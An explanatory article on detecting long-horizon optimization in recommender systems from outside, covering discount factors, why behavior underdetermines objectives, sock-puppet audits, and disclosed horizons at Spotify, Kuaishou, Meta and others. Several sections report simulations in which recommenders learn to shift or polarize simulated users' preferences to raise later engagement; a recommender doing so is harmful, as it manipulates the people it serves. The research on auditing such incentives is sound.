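# Detecting long-horizon optimization in deployed systems from the outside

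## Objectives, planning horizons and what an outsider can see

Recommender systems choose the next video on YouTube and TikTok and the order of posts on X. Pricing software sets fares and rents, and chatbots answer questions. Engineers tune each of these systems to raise some number, and they decide, on purpose or by default, how much of the future that number covers. It might cover one click, an evening's viewing, or whether the customer is still using the product next month. Companies rarely publish the number or its time span. Detecting long-horizon optimization from the outside means trying to infer both from what a system does, without access to its code, training data or logs.

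### Rewards and how far ahead they count

A system's *objective* is the quantity its makers train or tune it to increase, such as minutes watched or the chance that a user returns. A *reward* is the score a single choice earns toward that objective. A video app might give a recommendation 1 if the viewer finishes the video and 0 otherwise. The *planning horizon* is how far into the future engineers count a choice's consequences when they optimize the system. Long-horizon optimization means choosing what to show now for its effect on rewards many steps, days or months later.

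The usual mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which software learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward. The learner maximizes a discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the immediate reward of the present choice, r₂ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of each reward further in the future. If γ = 0, every term after r₁ is zero and the system is *myopic*, meaning it maximizes only the immediate reward of each choice.

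If every reward equals 1, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ), which engineers use as a rule of thumb for the horizon. A γ of 0.9 gives ten steps. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) matches 0.5 to two steps and 0.875 to eight. The horizon is not a hard cutoff, since with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps later still keeps about 35% of its value. Its duration also depends on the length of a step. Ten steps last five minutes if each step is a 30-second video, and ten days if each is a day of use.

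A small change in the discount factor γ can reverse a decision. In a toy problem from Samiei and colleagues, one path gives a reward of 10 immediately, and the other gives nothing until a reward of 200 four steps later. The learner takes the 10 at γ = 0.4, where the later reward is worth 5.12, but waits at γ = 0.5, where it is worth 12.5.

In their other toy problem, it is harder to infer a learner's planning horizon from its choices. One path again pays 10 at once, while the alternative pays 0, then 50, then takes 50 away. The alternative is worth 8 at γ = 0.2, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and 8 again at γ = 0.8, so a very short-sighted learner and a rather far-sighted one both take the 10. This is a small example of the general result that behavior underdetermines objectives and horizons.

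### Where a long horizon can sit

The obvious place to look for a long planning horizon is the discount factor of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes recommenders as traditionally myopic, with a growing trend toward optimizing long-term engagement, typically by reinforcement learning. Optimizing engagement over days is hard because a user may see thousands of recommended items before returning the following week, and the algorithm has to work out which of them led to the return.

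A training label can set a model's horizon even when the model has no discount factor. Pinterest, where people save images ("Pins") to personal boards, scores each candidate Pin separately, using a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of several user actions. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a prediction of whether the user will save the Pin and then return to it. A click on the saved Pin counted as a return if it came within zero to six days, while scrolling past it counted only on the same day. In a two-month test on 24 million users, the change raised the number of active users by 0.1%.

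The label can be even less conspicuous when engineers choose an immediate signal because it predicts later behavior. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a way to screen for such signals. A candidate reward must be observable during or soon after a session, and must correlate with future visits, not just with activity that day. The test is whether behavior on one day predicts that a user with at most one active day in each of the previous two weeks will be active on at least three days in each of the next two. Meta used a similar approach for its chatbot. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), it chose "Love" reactions as a training signal partly because they correlated with users still being active 8 to 14 days after their first day. That later activity influenced the choice of signal but isn't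 part of the signal itself, which is available immediately.

Finally, the *outer loop* consists of the people and tests that retrain a system, set its weights and decide which version to keep. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop that included staff from seven platforms, separates four meanings of "the platform maximizes X". X may be a company-wide goal, such as daily users; a team's goal, checked over 6 to 12 months against a group of users who never received the new features; the measure that decides a launch after a test of a week or two; or a term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted chance of a click. A company can therefore guide its decisions by *retention*, meaning whether users come back after a day, a week or a month, while its ranking formula contains only predicted clicks.

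How long the staff wait before judging a version therefore matters a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's decision to rank tabloid-style videos lower. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. A team judging the change on watch time alone would have dropped it at three weeks.

Companies often tune a system to a substitute for their long-term goal. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains that most product changes at a subscription service move retention too little for an ordinary experiment to detect, so staff rely on faster substitutes. In the Netflix program that Chou analyzed, covering 15 tests, even the "north star" was plays rather than retention, and the substitute was clicks. At the median test size, about 5 million users per version, the best launch rule gave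 clicks 52% of the weight. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes earlier work at Netflix, where the company compared launch rules on 123 past tests, adopted a new substitute measure, and had computed it for 257 tests by the time of writing.

In simulation, an outer loop can make a myopic learner behave as if it planned. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a game in which a learner plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next. A simple learner with γ = 0 defected, as it should. The researchers then trained many such learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate,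 although γ was still 0.

A different algorithm, also with γ = 0 but with no outer loop, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so cooperation coincided with good rewards. Even someone who had read "γ = 0" in the source code would have guessed wrong about those runs. These are toy games, though, with automatic selection repeated many times. Staff choosing among a few dozen versions probably exert much weaker pressure, and the experiments don't measure how much weaker.

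### A long memory is something else

A system that uses data from a user's distant past does not necessarily plan for the user's future. *SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model at Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, that takes in up to 100,000 of a user's past interactions, roughly what a year of use can produce. The training signals named in the paper, such as whether the user finishes, clicks or skips a video, concern the user's response to the video at hand.

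Kuaishou, a rival short-video app, has a model with a similar memory. *ECHO* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a selector cuts 100,000 past events to 10,000, and a further step picks the 100 most relevant to each candidate video. The model then predicts how the user will respond to that video. But the company also tested the new version on live users, and it raised time spent by 0.240% in the main app and 0.373% in a lighter edition. Time spent is a wider measure than the response to any one video, and it belongs to the outer loop. If an outsider sees a feed revive an interest from last winter, that is evidence about the system's memory, but not about whether it plans ahead.

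### Incentive, behavior and harm

The planning horizon matters because users can change over time. Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender rewarded for correct predictions can improve its score by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. Changing users takes time, and the reward for it comes later. Training on rewards over many steps can reinforce the choices that led to the change, while training on single-step rewards gives those choices no direct credit for it.

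Myopic systems can still shift people's tastes in unwanted ways. In simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove simulated users' preferences toward one spot, and a myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. The long-horizon system scored 35% worse on the researchers' own measure of unwanted shifts. The simulated users followed a mathematical model of how tastes change, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much these shifts occur on real platforms.

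*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a system's incentives from its behavior. A system has an *incentive* for a behavior if the behavior would increase its reward during training. It may still not behave that way, because it had too little data, training or capacity to discover the behavior, or because it learned another strategy that works well enough. A system can also behave in a way it had no incentive for. For example, a chatbot can pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating text from the internet, without being rewarded for the effect on the reader.

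A system can have an incentive to change people without harming them. Software that picks the next math exercise, for example, has an incentive to change what students believe, and it is meant to do so. To call a change harmful, someone has to say what the person would have been like otherwise and which outcome is better. Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this without value judgments. Evidence of a long horizon is therefore evidence about incentives. It gives investigators a reason to look for certain behavior, but it doesn't prove that the behavior occurs or causes harm.

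### Three instruments for looking in

Outsiders mostly have what auditors call black-box access, meaning they can supply inputs and record outputs. Even that is difficult with a personalized feed, because the output depends on everything the account has done before, which in turn depended on what the feed had shown it. Outsiders mainly use three instruments.

A *sock puppet* is an account that researchers run, by script or with an AI model, to record what a platform serves it. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 of them on X for 24 days in November 2024. Each had one of 14 personas, and an AI model decided from the persona whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The researchers logged more than 200,000 appearances of posts. Because they controlled the accounts,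 they could change a declared age or location while keeping the persona the same, which no study of real people allows. Researchers using this method still cannot see the posts that the platform considered and rejected, its scores, or the rewards behind them. They also cannot learn whether a feed keeps real people coming back, because a sock puppet does not lose interest and quit unless someone programs it to.

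In a *data donation*, users give researchers their own records, obtained through a platform's export function, a legal request or a browser extension. The records may list the videos a person watched, with times, along with searches and likes. They are useful for studying long periods because they capture real behavior and can go back well before the study began. Depending on the platform and the method, they may omit items that the user scrolled past, or the reason an item appeared. The researcher has no control over what the donors did or saw, and cannot observe how the same donor would have behaved over the same period with a different feed.

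A *panel study* follows the behavior of the same recruited people over time. Tracking software on their phones or computers can record which sites and apps they open, for how long, and when they return, and researchers can add questionnaires. Researchers can therefore directly observe retention, which many companies say they care about, but not its cause. Someone may return on Thursday because of Tuesday's recommendations, or because of a notification, a friend's message or habit. Recruiting people is also expensive, as Morosini and colleagues note of human studies generally, and researchers can only study the kinds of people who sign up.

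### What is shown, what is optimized, how far ahead

Suppose that puppet accounts on a video app keep receiving the first episodes of long series. This supports a claim about what the app shows, at least to similar accounts during those weeks. It doesn't establish that the company optimizes watch time, since first episodes might also do well on completed videos or advertising revenue. Nor does it establish that the system optimizes over a long horizon, recommending the first episode because users will spend later evenings watching episodes two to nine. A myopic ranker would produce the same feed if people simply tend to finish first episodes. Distinguishing a long-horizon ranker from a myopic one requires a case in which the later rewards change and the immediate reward does not.

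## Why behavior alone rarely settles the objective or the horizon

Suppose a video app recommends one item per session. If it recommends item A to a casual user, they watch for 10 minutes and remain a casual user. If it recommends item B, perhaps the first episode of a long series, they watch for only 8 minutes but become a habitual user, who watches for 12 minutes in every later session whatever the app recommends.

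If the reward is minutes watched, recommending A every time is worth

10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1−γ)

and recommending B is worth

8 + 12γ + 12γ² + … = 8 + 12γ/(1−γ).

Multiplying both totals by (1−γ) gives 10 for A and 8 + 4γ for B, so the app should recommend B only if γ is above 0.5. Before that multiplication, the totals at γ = 0.3 are 14.3 for A and 13.1 for B. At γ = 0.9, they are 100 for A and 116 for B.

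An outsider who sees the app recommend B can conclude that γ is above 0.5 only if the reward is minutes watched. Suppose the company adds 2.5 points for recommending B to a casual user because an advertiser pays more for it. A myopic app then compares 10.5 with 10 and also recommends B. The extra points could instead be the company's estimate of how much B helps retention, like the return label at Pinterest. In that case, the long horizon is built into the reward, and γ is still 0.

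It doesn't help much to know how strongly the app favors B. Call the extra points b. Recommending A now just postpones B by a session, so the two sequences of rewards are 8 + b, 12, 12, … and 10, 8 + b, 12, …. B's lead is the difference between them:

lead = (b − 2) + γ(4 − b)

Suppose an outsider could somehow measure this lead and found it to be exactly 0.5 points. All of the following apps would fit:

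| Discount factor γ | Extra points b for recommending B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −11 |

The last row describes an app with a long horizon and a heavy penalty on B, perhaps for licensing costs. Every other discount factor below 1 also has a matching value of b. Behavior therefore narrows the possibilities to a set of reward and horizon pairs, and choosing among them requires other evidence.

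### The general results

Economists ran into this problem when they tried to infer people's patience from their decisions. In 1987 John Rust modeled how Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses, decided when to replace their engines. In models of this kind, called *dynamic discrete choice models*, the researcher sees the choices and tries to recover the rewards, the discount factor and the decision-maker's beliefs about what each choice leads to. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) credits Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that choices alone cannot reveal the discount factor. For any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1, some set of immediate rewards reproduces the observed choices perfectly.

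The proof works by subtraction. Given an assumption about why someone's choices vary, a researcher can infer from how often they pick each option how much more one option is worth in total than another. The researcher can then assume any γ, calculate what the future after each option would be worth, subtract that from the total, and call the remainder the immediate reward. Any remainder is allowed because nothing restricts the immediate reward. The table above uses b in this way.

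Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that counting unknowns gives the same answer. With two kinds of user and two items, behavior supplies two numbers, the probability of recommending B to each kind of user. Even if an outsider knew exactly how recommendations change users, they would still have to find three unknowns from those two numbers: two reward differences and a discount factor.

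The inferred horizon also depends on what researchers assume about why choices vary. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if researchers assume almost nothing about this randomness, every discount factor remains possible, even when they have assumed a formula for the rewards. In a feed, the variation could come from deliberate exploration, experiments, or whatever was uploaded that hour.

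A closely related problem in computer science is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means recovering a reward from observed behavior. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they found that a large set of rewards can make the same behavior optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behavior optimal. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives most clearly. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but it is the researcher's choice rather than something the behavior establishes.

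The ambiguity remains even when the discount factor is known. At γ = 0.9, the minutes-counting app makes the same recommendations as an app that earns 26 points for B, 10 for A and 10 for any session with a habitual user. The second app gains nothing from habits as such, but both apps' totals are 116 for B and 100 for A. The general method, which Rawat and Rust trace to Ng and colleagues (1999), assigns a number h to each kind of user. It then adds γ times the h of the user's next state to every reward and subtracts the h of the current state. These changes cancel out over time, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the choices. In this example, h is 0 for casual users and 20 for habitual ones.

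The two apps would differ if B stopped creating habits and both were retrained. The minutes-counting app would switch to A, which would now earn 10 against B's 8. The other would stick with B, which would earn 26 against A's 10. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved a general version for systems that choose with some built-in randomness: observing the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, resolves the ambiguity. Outsiders can't make a company run its system at two discount factors, so they have to change the environment instead.

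### What if the system is bad at maximizing?

All of these results assume the decision-maker is good at maximizing its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split behavior into a reward and a *planner*, meaning whatever turns the reward into actions, including any mistakes and biases. They show that any reward is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. One planner ignores the reward and outputs the observed behavior. Another is greedy and maximizes only the immediate reward. Its matching reward is 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for everything else. A third planner minimizes the negative of that reward.

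The greedy planner matters most here because it lets any recommender be described perfectly as myopic, however far ahead its makers optimized. More data can't rule this out, since the proof already assumes the observer knows the behavior completely. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these odd planner-reward pairs are among the simplest that fit, and that the explanation a person would find reasonable is usually more complex. Flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so simplicity can't even establish whether the system maximizes or minimizes something.

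Their paper is about people, whose planners nobody designed. Outsiders know more about commercial software, because engineers built it to raise something they could measure and tested whether it did. It therefore seems safe to rule out that a recommender minimizes its reward, but much less safe to rule out that it is a greedy planner with a complicated reward, because ranking systems such as Pinterest's are built that way. Outsiders therefore need quite specific knowledge about the system, which can come from company papers and court records. For pricing software, money is a plausible reward, and economists can test how much a seller would regret its choices.

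### Changing the future but not the present

The standard solution to the problem is an *exclusion restriction*, a factor known to change future rewards but not the immediate one. If the system's behavior changes in response to that factor, the system must be taking future rewards into account.

Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance, based on a study by Finkelstein and colleagues (2015). Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510. From there up to $5,726, they paid the full cost. Suppose two patients have spent $1,500 and $2,400 by November. Each pays the same share of today's prescription, but the second is about to lose the discount. If patients are myopic, they won't respond to this until they pass $2,510, but if they look ahead, those close to that threshold will start to cut back earlier.

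In the app, the equivalent is a second group, casual users for whom B creates no habit. For them, the future is the same after either item, so B's lead is b − 2. Measuring the lead in both groups determines both b and γ. If the lead is −1 for casual users, b must be 1. If it is 0.5 for users who do form habits, the formula then gives γ = 0.5.

The invented case is unusually easy because B's effect on the comparison lasts only one session. Abbring and Daljord show that, in general, an exclusion restriction leaves a list of possible discount factors, which is finite once values very close to 1 are ruled out. In one of their constructed examples, with three states and two options, γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 explain the same choices equally well. By the rule of thumb 1/(1−γ), those are horizons of about 1.5 and 20 steps. This happens because γ sets how much the future counts and also changes how much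 is at stake in it, so a low γ combined with a large difference in future value can produce the same response as a high γ combined with a small one.

The list of possible discount factors shrinks to a single value in some problems where the decision-maker can reset the state, as when replacing a bus engine returns its mileage to zero. More generally, if the effect of the initial choice disappears after a fixed number of steps of following one reference option, there are at most that many possible values. The effects of a recommendation could last for months, so an auditor of a feed might be left with many possible values. Even a complete lack of response doesn't always prove myopia, since gains and losses at different times can cancel out at some positive γ. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) notes that applied studies usually pin down the discount factor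 by adding assumptions about the form of the rewards.

A company's discount rate also need not be constant. For example, a label that records whether a user returns within seven days counts the whole week equally and ignores day eight. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) considers a modest extension of constant discounting, which applies one extra reduction to everything after the present. It uses two exclusion restrictions. The restriction on second-period choices reveals the combined weight on the third period, and the restriction on first-period choices adds another period's data to help separate the extra reduction from ordinary discounting. Outsiders will probably need several such comparisons to learn how a company weights different periods, and not just whether it looks ahead.

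### An audit built on return visits

Researchers can use sock puppets to create an exclusion restriction, because they decide when each account comes back. They could run two groups of accounts that behave identically within a session, watching the same items for the same time, liking the same posts and leaving after the same number of minutes. Accounts in the *dependent* group return the next day only if they were shown an item of type B. Accounts in the *independent* group return on a schedule unrelated to what they saw.

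In the invented case, three apps would respond as follows if each could accurately predict how the accounts behaved. "Dependent" means that B creates the habit, and "independent" means that later sessions are the same whatever the app recommends.

| App | Recommends to dependent accounts | Recommends to independent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes only, γ = 0 | A | A |
| Minutes plus 2.5 points for B, γ = 0 | B | B |
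| Minutes only, γ = 0.625 | B | A |

The evidence for a long horizon is the difference in how much B the system shows the two groups. The overall amount of B isn't informative, since a bonus for showing B can produce any amount. A third group, whose members return only if they did *not* see B, would be a useful check, because a long-horizon system should show them less B than it shows the independent group.

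The same idea appears in Kenton and colleagues' definition of agency, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. The audit changes one such effect, the link between a recommendation and the next visit, and checks whether the recommendations change too.

If dependent accounts return less often, their feeds may differ from those of independent accounts simply because they have been away longer. To control for this, researchers could have each independent account copy the visiting dates of a randomly chosen dependent account. Both groups would then have the same pattern of visits, but only the dependent accounts' visits would depend on their own feeds.

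A subtler problem is that the ranker works with *predicted* rewards. Suppose real people who come back after first episodes also tend to finish them. A myopic ranker that takes visit history as an input would then predict more finished episodes for the dependent accounts and show them more first episodes. Accounts in both groups would watch for the same time, but the ranker's predictions for them would differ, so the exclusion restriction would fail. Giving every account a long, identical record of watching such items should reduce this problem but might not remove it. Researchers would also need many accounts, because each one makes only one return decision a day. The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues lasted 24 days, which would allow at most 24 decisions per account.

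### The ranker learned from everyone else

The main obstacle is that a deployed system learns its *policy* (the rule for choosing what to show) from all its users, so a few hundred research accounts hardly affect the training data. Researchers can make an account's return depend on item B, but the ranker may still treat that account like the average user.

This could hide even a very long horizon. Suppose B does turn most real users into habitual ones, and the company optimizes minutes at γ = 0.9. The ranker has learned that B leads to more minutes later, so it recommends B to both groups. This matches the middle row of the table, which shows a myopic app with a bonus for B. If B has no such effect on the average user, the ranker recommends A to both groups, matching the myopic app in the top row.

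Economists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the decision-maker's beliefs match what happens. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It may be reasonable for a bus manager with years of experience, but in this audit the researchers deliberately violate it by changing what happens after a recommendation without changing the ranker's learned predictions.

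A positive result from this test is therefore more informative than a negative one. If the feed responds to an account's return pattern, and researchers can rule out the forecasting problem, that is good evidence of a long horizon. If it doesn't respond, the system may be myopic, or it may never have learned to recognize the pattern. A response is more likely if the ranker receives a record of each account's past visits and what preceded them, and if enough real users behave like the dependent accounts. Models with memories as long as Douyin's could in principle receive such records.

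Researchers could instead look for existing differences among users. The feed may affect whether newcomers return more than it affects people who open the app every day to read messages, and the ranker has plenty of data on both groups. But newcomers probably also respond differently to the item in front of them, so both the immediate and future rewards differ between the groups.

A deadline can also help identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord describe a study of cellphone plans by Yao and colleagues (2012), who argued that choices in the final period reveal immediate rewards, because there is no future left to consider, and that choices in the preceding period then reveal the discount factor. An app's closure doesn't offer the same opportunity unless its engineers add the closing date to the ranker's inputs, because a ranker trained on ordinary days has no other signal that a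 day is the last. The company could learn much more than any outsider by changing how recommendations affect later rewards for a large random group of users and retraining the system on the results.

### Far-sighted effects from myopic training

Even if an audit established that a ranker was myopic, the outer loop could still produce effects that look planned, as it did in the cooperation game of Krueger and colleagues. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. For a recommender, the change can be in individual users' interests or in the mix of users. An outlet that publishes inflammatory material may drive moderate readers away, which changes its average reader without changing any reader's mind. Its click predictions may then improve because the remaining readers are easier to predict.

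Krueger and colleagues built a simple prediction task to test whether learners exploit such shifts. A learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if its guess for one of them is above 0.5, the other number has no randomness in the next round. A bad guess now therefore makes the next round easier. Learners given ordinary training, which corrects each guess using only that guess's error, did not learn to exploit this. When the researchers added the same kind of outer loop as in the game, many learners did.

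Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender whose users' interests shifted with what they saw. When the same kind of outer loop was added, interests drifted earlier, faster and further. At equal accuracy, the mix of users had also changed more. The drift was built into the simulation, so the result concerns how much the outer loop increases it, not whether real readers' interests drift.

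This matters for the audit because staff choose between versions of a feed by their average results. A feed chosen this way need not react to one account's return pattern, so the audit would miss any far-sighted effects that come from the selection process.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tasks but not in the news simulation. Ordinary product tests, by contrast, usually keep each user on the same version throughout, so a version benefits from any habits it creates.

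### Simulated users whose tastes change

Simulations can show what long-horizon training does when the researchers know everything about the users. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study recommenders that influence users' opinions to increase later engagement, which they call *user tampering*. They start with a causal diagram in which a recommendation can change a user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. A system that maximizes reward over many steps has an incentive to use this path.

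The system has no direct record of users' opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, although Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A system can still learn that some early recommendations make later ones more successful without knowing why people click. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize users with early recommendations and then serve them content that matched. The simulation was far smaller than any real platform, and they designed its users to reproduce a known cause of opinion change.

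The simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. Both myopic and long-horizon recommenders shifted users' tastes in it. The simulation represented tastes as directions on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes were around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users there. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setup in which a long-horizon system would act on this incentive.

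They also trained versions with a different reward, which gave credit for items that users would have enjoyed with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The results, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories, were:

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, judged by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
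| Long-horizon, engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Myopic, changed reward | 6.20 | 3.61 |
| Long-horizon, changed reward | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The two long-horizon systems have the highest and the lowest scores in the last column. The one rewarded only for engagement moved users furthest from what they originally liked, while the one with the changed reward kept them closest to it. Someone who could measure only how far users' tastes had moved would probably have called this last system the most short-sighted of the four.

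## What company papers and court records reveal about real horizons

Auditors can test their methods only against systems whose objective and horizon somebody has disclosed. The disclosures so far include engineers' papers about their own products, X's published ranking code, a leaked TikTok document, and exhibits from lawsuits. The papers give the most detail on horizons, but companies choose which to publish and probably hold back most of the failures.

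### Spotify's 60-day podcast score

Spotify, the audio-streaming service, used to recommend whichever podcast a user was most likely to play straight away. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a replacement that also counts how often the user will come back to the show over the next two months. For a show that the user has never played, the score is

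score = p × (1 + v)

Here p is the predicted chance that the user plays the show if Spotify recommends it, and v is the predicted number of days, out of the next 59, on which they play it again. The 1 stands for the first day. Suppose show A has a 10% chance of a first listen and an average of 1 return day, while show B has a 6% chance and 4 return days. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.3, so the new system recommends B, whereas the old one would have recommended A.

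Every day in the 60-day window counts equally, and later days don't count. The engineers chose 60 days because it is long enough for a listening habit to show up and short enough to test. The window is also much longer than those in the earlier systems they review, such as one at YouTube that looked ahead only to the end of a viewing session. As with Pinterest's return label, the long horizon comes from what the model learns to predict.

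To estimate v for a given show, Spotify takes the people who first played it more than 60 days ago and counts the days on which each of them returned. It then fits a formula that predicts those counts from the numerical taste profile it already keeps for every user, and uses the formula to predict how often a new listener with similar tastes would return.

This works only under strong assumptions. One is that recommending a show affects listening to that show and no other. The researchers acknowledge that this is probably false, since a new podcast may replace an old one, lead to similar ones, or annoy the user into closing the app. They also assume that how someone found a show doesn't affect how often they return, so a person who first played it after seeing a banner should return as often as a similar person who searched for it. The second assumption lets Spotify pool first listens from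 the whole app over a long period, instead of relying on the few that came from one banner.

The underlying theory also assumes that users leave Spotify at a fixed rate, whatever it recommends, so a recommendation gets no credit for keeping a subscriber. The system has a 60-day horizon, but its objective is the number of days a user spends with a particular show, not retention on the app.

Spotify tried the method on a home-screen banner in twelve markets. Each user got one recommendation, chosen from the 3 to 74 shows that editors had picked for their market, and the researchers followed the results for 60 days. They compared four ways of choosing, including the old one. For 37% of users, all four picked the same show. Among the rest, the new method led to fewer first listens than the old one but 81% more minutes with the recommended show and 32% more days of listening to it. The new method's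 predictions of return days were almost exactly right, which supports the assumption that it doesn't matter how people find a show.

The 81% applies to a single show per user. A second, nine-week test reordered a whole row of podcast suggestions and measured listening to all podcasts. By the eighth week, listening was 1.7% higher than in the comparison group. The gain took weeks to build, so an early reading would have understated it. Because the result covers all podcasts, the new shows can't simply have replaced old ones, although they may have replaced some music. Spotify now uses the method in several parts of the app.

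The researchers also show why they didn't just measure total listening. Reusing data from the banner test, they tried to estimate the value of the old and new methods directly by averaging each group's podcast minutes across all shows for 60 days. Even with a sample of 2.56 million, they couldn't tell the two methods apart. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) was more than 350 times larger than with their own approach. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the direct approach would need over 120,000 times as much data to be equally precise.

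The effect of one banner is hard to measure because people's listening varies enormously for unrelated reasons. Maystre and colleagues compare the task to measuring the effect of a single unhealthy meal on lifetime health. A working recommender has a harder task, since it has to compare thousands of individual shows for many kinds of listener, and the researchers call random trials on that scale unrealistic even for Spotify. Their own method is much more precise than the direct estimate because it assumes away most of what that estimate tries to measure. If a recommendation reduced listening to other shows, the method's score would miss it.

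### Shorter horizons and smaller adjustments

Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video app, uses reinforcement learning to bring viewers back sooner, as Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. Meta has tested a long-term adjustment to an auction that decides which ad a user sees, as Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) describe in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Two papers from July 2026 deal with single sessions. One is Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. In the other, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), mainly from the AI unit of the Russian internet company VK, train a music recommender on recorded listening.

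| Company | Reward | Time span | Part of the system changed | Gain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Days on which the user plays the recommended show | 60 days | A banner; a row of podcasts | +81% minutes with the show; +1.7% podcast minutes | In use in parts of the app |
| Kuaishou | Shorter wait until the next visit, plus watch time and interactions | About 20 visits (γ = 0.95 per visit) | Weights on eight existing models | +0.45% app opens; +0.2% daily users | Fully launched |
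| Meta | Conversions, such as purchases | 15 days (γ about 0.8 per day) | At most 8% of an ad's score | +4% to +10% conversions | Tested on 40 million users |
| Pinterest | Later saves, downloads and similar actions | Rest of the session | Extra terms in the ranking formula | +0.1% to +0.5% sessions with a meaningful action | In use in four parts of the app |
| VK | Likes and share of each track heard | One session (γ = 0.9 per track) | First selection of candidate tracks | +0.2% to +10% estimated reward | Tested only on recorded data |

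Kuaishou's system acts each time the app requests another batch of six videos, which can happen many times in a visit. If its engineers applied a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per request, a reward 50 requests away would keep less than 8% of its value, and the next visit would hardly matter. They therefore apply no discount within a visit and a factor of 0.95 between visits. By the rule of thumb, that gives a horizon of 20 visits, or five days for someone who opens the app four times a day.

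The learning system at Kuaishou sets how much weight to give the predictions of eight existing models, which predict responses such as watch time, likes and follows. It does not pick videos itself. In the live test, its lead over an older way of setting the weights grew slowly for 80 days, then rose sharply until about day 100. Next-day retention ended up only 0.053% higher, although the engineers regard anything above 0.01% as statistically significant on platforms of this size.

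Meta's adjustment was small by design. Its ordinary auction multiplies an advertiser's bid by the predicted chance of an immediate conversion, meaning that the user does what the advertiser wants, such as buying or subscribing. The test version used

score = 0.04 × ordinary score + 0.96 × predicted conversions over the window

Xu and colleagues kept the second term below 8% of the total, though someone who read the formula in published code might conclude that the long term dominates. They set this limit because the auction brings in much of the revenue and they didn't want to change it much without more testing. Given the weight in the formula, the limit requires ordinary scores to be at least 276 times as large as predicted conversions. The second term can therefore change the winner only in close contests, where the new winner's ordinary score is at least 92% of the highest. Although the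 window is 15 days, a daily γ of 0.8 gives a horizon of only five days by the rule of thumb.

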